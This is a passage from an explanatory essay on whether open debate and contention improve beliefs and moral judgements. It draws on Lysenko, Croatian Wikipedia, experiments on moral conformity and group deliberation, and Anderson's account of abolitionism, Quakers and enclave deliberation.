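This is better evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia studies provide, because scientists don't usually choose when to die, and the study compares the affected fields with others that had been developing in the same way. It shows that a dominant figure can delay new approaches, but not that anyone in the field believed something false. Citations show that a paper influenced other scientists, not that it was right, and the star's speciality may have been accurate but running out of interesting questions.

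### Isolation, political power or poor methods

A community may shut out challengers by not hearing them or by punishing them. If its members also have poor ways of testing their beliefs, letting critics in would help only if the critics had better ones.

| Case | Could members hear critics? | What could leaders do to critics? | How did members test claims? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian Wikipedia | Yes, in newspapers and other editions | Delete their work and block them | Wikipedia required reliable sources, but administrators ignored this |
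| Soviet biology | Yes until 1948, with difficulty afterwards | Dismiss or imprison them | Lysenko used questionnaires and few proper comparisons |
| Fields with a star scientist | Yes | Usually little | Ordinary experiments and review by other scientists |

On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators' power caused most of the damage. Their opponents were easy to find and had good sources, and articles improved once the administrators could no longer block these opponents. The community's isolation was partly a result of that power, since the administrators had driven their critics elsewhere.

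Lysenko's poor methods explain his errors, but he lasted because first Stalin and then Khrushchev protected him. Plenty of scientists with poor methods do little harm because their colleagues ignore them. The historian David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that officials supported Lysenko mainly because he offered quick solutions to a farming crisis, rather than because his biology suited Marxist philosophy. If so, the leaders also used a poor method, judging scientists by how much they promised. Isolation from foreign science made matters worse, but Soviet geneticists already knew enough to refute him.

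The specialities led by star scientists had neither censorship nor obviously bad methods, and whatever held outsiders back was much weaker than in the other two cases. This is also the only sample of the three that researchers did not choose because something had gone wrong. The Croatian Wikipedia and Soviet biology are famous for their failures, so they show how insulation can let errors persist for years but not how often it does. To find that out, researchers would need a list of insulated communities drawn up before anybody knew which were mistaken.

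## Whether contested debate improves moral judgements

Inspectors could refute Lysenko by measuring how much milk his cows gave, but no measurement can settle whether slavery is wrong. Most people now think that humanity's rejection of slavery in the nineteenth century was moral learning and not just a change of opinion. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) asks how anyone could know that without assuming that today's opinions are right. Researchers who run experiments on moral discussion face the same problem whenever people change their verdicts.

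### What would make a moral judgement better

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If a village forbids newcomers to use its well because the villagers think newcomers carry disease, realists would say that a better judgement about the ban is one closer to the truth. This definition is clear, but researchers cannot use it to measure whether a judgement has improved.

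A more practical test is to look for factual mistakes and inconsistencies. If newcomers carry no more disease than the villagers, the rule rests on an error. If the villagers drink from other villages' wells when they travel, they claim a right they deny to strangers, and they need to explain the difference. People with very different moral theories can agree that such faults weaken a judgement. But a judgement can be free of them and still be bad, since a well-informed and consistent villager may not care whether newcomers go thirsty.

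Other philosophers ask whether informed and impartial people could accept the judgement. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, race or sex. A villager who didn't know whether he was a newcomer would be unlikely to vote to close the well to newcomers. The cognitive scientist Anita Keshmirian points out in her doctoral thesis on moral decisions in groups that people in real discussions know who they are and what they stand to lose. Anderson, in an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), describes morality as the principles that "we can will together". She argues that what people can accept is partly a factual question, which philosophers thinking alone are badly placed to answer.

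Even if morality is what people could agree on, debate doesn't necessarily improve moral judgements, because people can agree when they know too little. In the computer model in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, groups with limited information sometimes reach a consensus when full information would have left them fundamentally divided. Similarly, if newcomers to a community accept a rule because they also believe a story about disease, their acceptance doesn't justify the rule.

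### Conformity about right and wrong

In 2013 Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins adapted Asch's conformity experiment to moral dilemmas. Participants judged whether actions were permissible, either alone or beside accomplices posing as fellow participants, who mostly gave the opposite of the usual answer. People found normally acceptable actions less acceptable when the accomplices objected, and normally unacceptable actions more acceptable when the accomplices approved. Because the accomplices were following a script, their answers were no evidence about the dilemmas, and moving towards them did not improve participants' judgements.

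In *Conformorality*, Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) also found that people conform about moral norms, especially when the presence of others is stronger. People can conform even when they meet only by video call. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska had 120 people answer dilemmas on Zoom, either alone or with strangers whom the researchers had told what to say, and found conformity on half of the dilemmas.

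*When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019) comes closer to showing that a group can make moral judgements worse, because it used norms on which almost everyone agrees. Participants often matched a group that judged against the norm, especially when the case was ambiguous, and most of them then came to agree with the group in private. If the shared norm was right, their judgements became less accurate, but a shared norm can be wrong, as norms that permitted slavery were.

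People can also be swayed by strangers they never meet. The experiment in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* used 135 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and rated their confidence. Some then saw how the forum's verdicts had split, some saw how certain each side had been, and some saw both. A control group instead picked topics for each dispute. Everyone then judged the disputes again without having seen any arguments.

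| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Kept their verdict and became more confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about other people's verdicts | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The right-hand column leaves out people who started at full confidence, since they could not become more certain. People were more likely to waver when more of the forum disagreed with them. Those in the minority wavered less when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. The researchers point out that such certainty can help a minority withstand pressure but can also keep it from correcting a mistake.

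Following the forum's majority might be sensible if its users were usually right and judged independently, as Condorcet's theorem requires. But nobody knows whether Reddit users are usually right about family quarrels, and they may have read one another's comments before giving a verdict.

### Whether reasons change moral decisions

Mill expected people to improve their opinions by hearing the other side's reasons. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*. People chose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then read and rated reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both, and decided again. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whatever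 they read, and that decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did.

Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it. Stanley and colleagues attribute participants' resistance partly to this bias. But an unbiased person who chose an option because the reasons for it seemed stronger would give the same ratings. The reasons may also have been familiar. A person who has already considered that pushing one man off a bridge would save five others learns nothing from reading it again. A list of reasons is also a poor substitute for an opponent, because it can't respond when a reader dismisses it on weak grounds.

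People do respond to some reasons. Psychologists have long used a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, to argue that moral judgements come from disgust. People condemn the pair but struggle to say why. When Stanley (2019) drew attention to harms that could have happened in such cases but didn't, people judged the acts more severely. They were treating risk as a reason, much as they would condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. It is less clear whether they judged better, since the researchers pointed out only considerations against the acts.

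Moral judgements also change without new reasons. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged the same dilemmas in several sessions. Those who had changed their minds by the second session were more likely than others to change again by the third. Few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a case or discussed it. If an experiment only compares judgements before and after a debate, researchers could mistake such changes for persuasion.

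### Groups and the greater good

Many experiments on moral discussion use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, generally accept the harm. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, asked people to judge such dilemmas privately, then in groups of four or five, then privately again. The groups' joint verdicts were more utilitarian than their members' private ones.

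People's private judgements did not change after the discussion. According to the paper's highlights, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, people agreed to a group judgement that they did not necessarily accept themselves. Groups also reported less stress than individuals, and Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that being in a group made it easier to accept breaking a moral rule.

Calling this an improvement assumes that the utilitarian answer is better. One argument that it is uses Rawls's test, in which people imagine not knowing which person in a dilemma they would be. Keshmirian's thesis cites experiments in which people who did this tended to choose the greater good. If impartial people choose that way, group judgements may be closer to impartial than individual ones. But as far as anyone knows, the groups weren't reasoning impartially, and they may only have felt less responsible.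 Stress might distort judgement about killing, or it might be an appropriate response to killing.

Discussion does not always shift people towards utilitarian verdicts. In the thesis *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people in a culture that emphasises ties between people gave utilitarian answers 52.9% of the time on first instinct, 43.7% after thinking alone and 37.0% after group discussion. The discussion came last, so the final fall may have continued the earlier decline. The thesis also describes a study in which people who discussed how to share scarce resources did more for the worst-off and less for the total benefit.

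Researchers also disagree about what drives the groups' judgements. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* measures concern for consequences and concern for moral rules separately, and finds that groups cared more about consequences than individuals did, but no less about rules. If that is right, discussion may bring out considerations that people miss alone. Thinking alone about one's reasons seems to have a different effect. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, it made people more sensitive to moral rules.

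### Agreement in groups of three

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied whether people can agree on questions that sharply divide them. They tested live audiences of 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. People rated how acceptable various actions were, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. One scenario was the story of the brother and sister, and in another, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby so that the rest of the family will survive. Depending on the scenario, 34% to 56% of people chose 0 or 10.

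Groups of three then had two minutes per scenario to agree on a rating, with no reward for agreeing. The most successful groups tended to have a confident member with a middling view, whom the researchers call a "confident gray", and two less confident members with views further from the middle. The member in the middle had the most influence on the agreed rating. In Buenos Aires, people also gave private ratings afterwards. In groups that had agreed, the two outer members had moved towards each other's first ratings. In groups that hadn't agreed, they had no detectable effect on each other.

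Discussion made the group's average less extreme in 42.5% of the debates and more extreme in 41.1%. The direction depended partly on where the middle member stood. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle member is at 9. If the others move towards her, the group agrees on something more extreme than its starting average.

These groups got better at agreeing, but the experiment doesn't show that their judgements improved. The middle position depends on who is in the group. In an argument about slavery between a planter, an abolitionist and a cautious reformer, the reformer would be the confident gray, and his compromise would keep people enslaved for decades.

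### What the abolitionists' debates left out

The Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out when majorities are likely to be right, was one supporter of that compromise. He opposed slavery but feared that sudden freedom would ruin slaveholders and wreck the economy, so he proposed to free people gradually. Under his plan, most of those born into slavery in his day would have stayed enslaved for decades. He thought women should have equal rights at once, because anything less violated their rights. He accepted that slavery violated rights too, yet was willing to wait to end it, and Anderson infers from this contrast that he was biased.

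Condorcet's judgement was inconsistent, and his own reasoning didn't correct it. He might have replied that the two cases differed because giving women the vote would not bankrupt anyone. But he would then have been counting the slaveholders' losses and ignoring the harm that delaying abolition would do to the people they enslaved, an omission that an enslaved person in the discussion would probably have noticed.

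Anderson argues that powerful people rarely notice their moral mistakes by themselves, because the rules they make suit them. Slaveholders published volumes claiming that the people they enslaved were content and better off than poor workers in the North. Abolitionists could dispute this indefinitely, but the escapes were better evidence. Enslaved people kept fleeing to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves.

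The escapes are Anderson's strongest example, because they were evidence against the slaveholders' factual claim that enslaved people were content. That evidence is relevant to any moral theory in which people's contentment matters. It also came from the people whose condition was in dispute, and a debate among white philosophers could not have produced it.

Anderson uses "contention" for the many ways people challenge a rule, including argument, lawsuits, boycotts, strikes and revolution. She thinks it corrects bias by making the powerful deal with people they would otherwise ignore, and compares it to the precautions scientists take against wishful thinking in drug trials. Contention doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, but it gives people more reason to trust one. It can also continue after a law has changed. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how freed people in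 Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work, and so influenced what others understood freedom to mean.

The case of John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", suggests that outside pressure can do much to change moral judgements. He captained slave ships as a young man and, though deeply religious, had no scruples about it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Anderson, he looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. By then he had been out of the business for about thirty years, so he had no profits left to protect, and decades of private prayer and reflection had not changed his view.

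### How the South kept the argument out

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society began mailing large numbers of pamphlets to the southern states. A mob in Charleston, South Carolina, seized sacks of them from the post office and burned them. The postmaster general let southern postmasters hold back such mail, and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban it. Congress did not, but many southern postmasters kept refusing to deliver it, and southern states punished people who circulated antislavery writing.

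Abolitionists also sent Congress petitions, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss them. Southern members led the campaign for this "gag rule", and some northern members voted for it. John Quincy Adams, a former president who had returned to Congress, fought it for eight years. Many northerners with little interest in slavery were angry that the House was ignoring citizens' petitions, so the rule probably won the abolitionists some allies.

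White southerners could therefore read a great deal about contented slaves and very little by people who had escaped. Their leaders also told them that abolitionists wanted to start a slave revolt, which gave them a reason to dismiss any antislavery writing that did reach them. In Nguyen's terms, the censors created a bubble and the accusations helped turn it into an echo chamber.

Open debate might not have changed southern minds, because slaveholders had a fortune at stake. Virginia's legislature openly debated gradual emancipation in the winter of 1831–32, after an uprising led by the enslaved preacher Nat Turner, and decided not to act. All the legislators were white men, so the debate lacked the participants Anderson thinks most important. Slavery in the United States ended with a war, and few of the defeated slaveholders were persuaded that it was wrong.

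### Doubts about contention

The Civil War also raises a difficulty for Anderson's argument. She treats mass resistance as strong evidence that people cannot accept a rule. Slaveholders resisted emancipation strongly enough to fight a war over it, and later generations of white southerners marched against desegregation. If resistance alone is evidence, then theirs is evidence against emancipation and desegregation.

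The weight of each side's complaint depends on what that side was resisting and whether impartial people could accept the complaint. The enslaved objected to forced labour, and slaveholders objected to losing the use of other people's labour. Someone who didn't know which of the two they would be could hardly give these complaints equal weight. This reply relies on the test of impartiality, so contention supplies evidence about who objects and why, but people still have to judge that evidence.

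Animals, infants and people not yet born can't publish testimony or organise a boycott. Yet many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and children because other people argued on their behalf. The participation of those affected therefore seems to help moral progress greatly without being essential to it.

A good argument also does not spread just because someone is free to make it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why a British campaign against the slave trade began only in the late 1780s, when Britons had long been able to read arguments against slavery. Broadly, he answers that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the right circumstances. If he is right, open debate alone does not explain the campaign's timing, because the arguments also needed a political opening.

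### The Quakers

Quakers, a close-knit religious community, were among the first to turn against slaveholding. They ran their own schools, disapproved of marriage to outsiders and could expel, or "disown", members who broke the rules. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, asking readers whether they would want to be treated the same way. Larger Quaker meetings considered it and declined to act. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the most important Quaker body in the colonies, barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in church business. In 1776 it decided to disown members who would not free the people they held.

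The Quakers' close ties helped the case against slavery in some ways. The preacher John Woolman spent years visiting slaveholding members at home and urging them to free their slaves. They might well have thrown out a stranger who said the same things. Once most members accepted the case, the threat of expulsion pushed the rest to comply, though such pressure can also keep a bad idea alive.

It also protected slaveholding for a long time. The decision of 1776 came 88 years after the Germantown protest, and many leading Quakers in between had owned slaves. At a meeting in 1738, Benjamin Lay ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the people around him to represent the blood of the enslaved. The Quakers disowned him. Dissenters like Lay and Woolman did much to change the Quakers' minds eventually, though the community tolerated some dissenters better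 than others.

Other close religious communities took the opposite view of slavery. In 1845 white Baptists in the South broke away from northern Baptists after a dispute over whether slaveholders could serve as missionaries, and founded the Southern Baptist Convention. A close-knit community can entrench either view, so the Quakers are not evidence that closeness itself produces moral insight.

The Quakers also promoted their conclusion outside their own community. They supplied nine of the twelve founding members of the committee that began the British campaign in 1787, and they worked with Anglicans who could reach people they could not. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Anthis and Anthis (2017) try to explain both decisions in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*. According to the introduction to an 80,000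 Hours interview with Brown, general opposition took about 150 years to grow into a widespread movement.

### Enclaves for people whom others ignore

The political philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that people with little power need their own places to talk, which she called "subaltern counterpublics" ("subaltern" means subordinate). Her main example was the American feminist movement, which had its own bookshops, journals, conferences and festivals. Members could work out what they thought away from the wider public, then go back and argue for it. They developed new terms in the process, such as "sexual harassment".

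The term "sexual harassment" came out of a discussion among like-minded people. In 1975 women at Cornell University were helping Carmita Wood, who had left her job there because of a senior man's advances and been refused unemployment benefit. When the women compared experiences, they found that nearly all of them had a similar story, and they chose a name for it. Like the people choosing between Ann and Ben, each of them had held one piece of the evidence. Had each woman complained separately, her employer could have treated her case as a personal quarrel. Opponents argued in court for years that sexual harassment was not unlawful discrimination, until the Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that it could be.

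The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also worked on the Colorado experiment, made a similar case for what he calls enclave deliberation. People of low status often stay quiet in mixed groups, so claims that deserve a hearing may never come up unless these people can first discuss them among themselves. But he thought the same discussions can push people towards positions with no merit, because like-minded groups become more extreme. He therefore wanted enclaves to stay in contact with people who disagree.

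White nationalists also have enclaves and think the wider public silences them. An outsider can't tell from a group's structure whether it is developing a neglected truth or repeating a prejudice, but its later behaviour gives some indication. The women at Cornell took their claim to people who had strong reasons to reject it, and the claim had to survive cross-examination. An enclave that answers outsiders only with abuse has not tested its ideas this way.

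### Who gets heard in a debate

A debate can favour articulate and powerful people even if its rules are fair. They have more practice at speaking in public, know the expected vocabulary, and others listen to them more readily. In 2012 Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker reported an experiment in which groups of five discussed how society should distribute income. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority rule, they spoke much less than their equal share and had less influence. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, or when women were the majority under majority rule. A debate's rules can therefore affect whose moral views influence the outcome.

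Abuse can keep people out of public debate. Anderson (2022) treats harassment and disinformation as "toxic discourse" that damages the search for truth. She gives the example of Mia Irizarry, whom a man followed and berated in a Chicago park in 2018 for wearing a shirt with the Puerto Rican flag. Someone who expects such treatment has good reason to avoid public debate, and if she does, the remaining participants hear less about her life.

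These are serious objections to assuming that whoever wins a debate is right. They are weaker objections to debate itself, because powerful people usually do even better when nobody may challenge them. Southern slaveholders had education, money and seats in Congress, yet they preferred burning abolitionist pamphlets to answering them, evidently because they thought open debate would weaken their position.

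Skill in argument did not always help the powerless, either. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became one of the abolitionists' finest speakers. He was so fluent that some northern listeners doubted he had ever been a slave. In 1845 he answered them with an autobiography that named the people who had held him. His owners could now trace him, so he left for Britain to avoid recapture and returned only after British supporters had bought his freedom.
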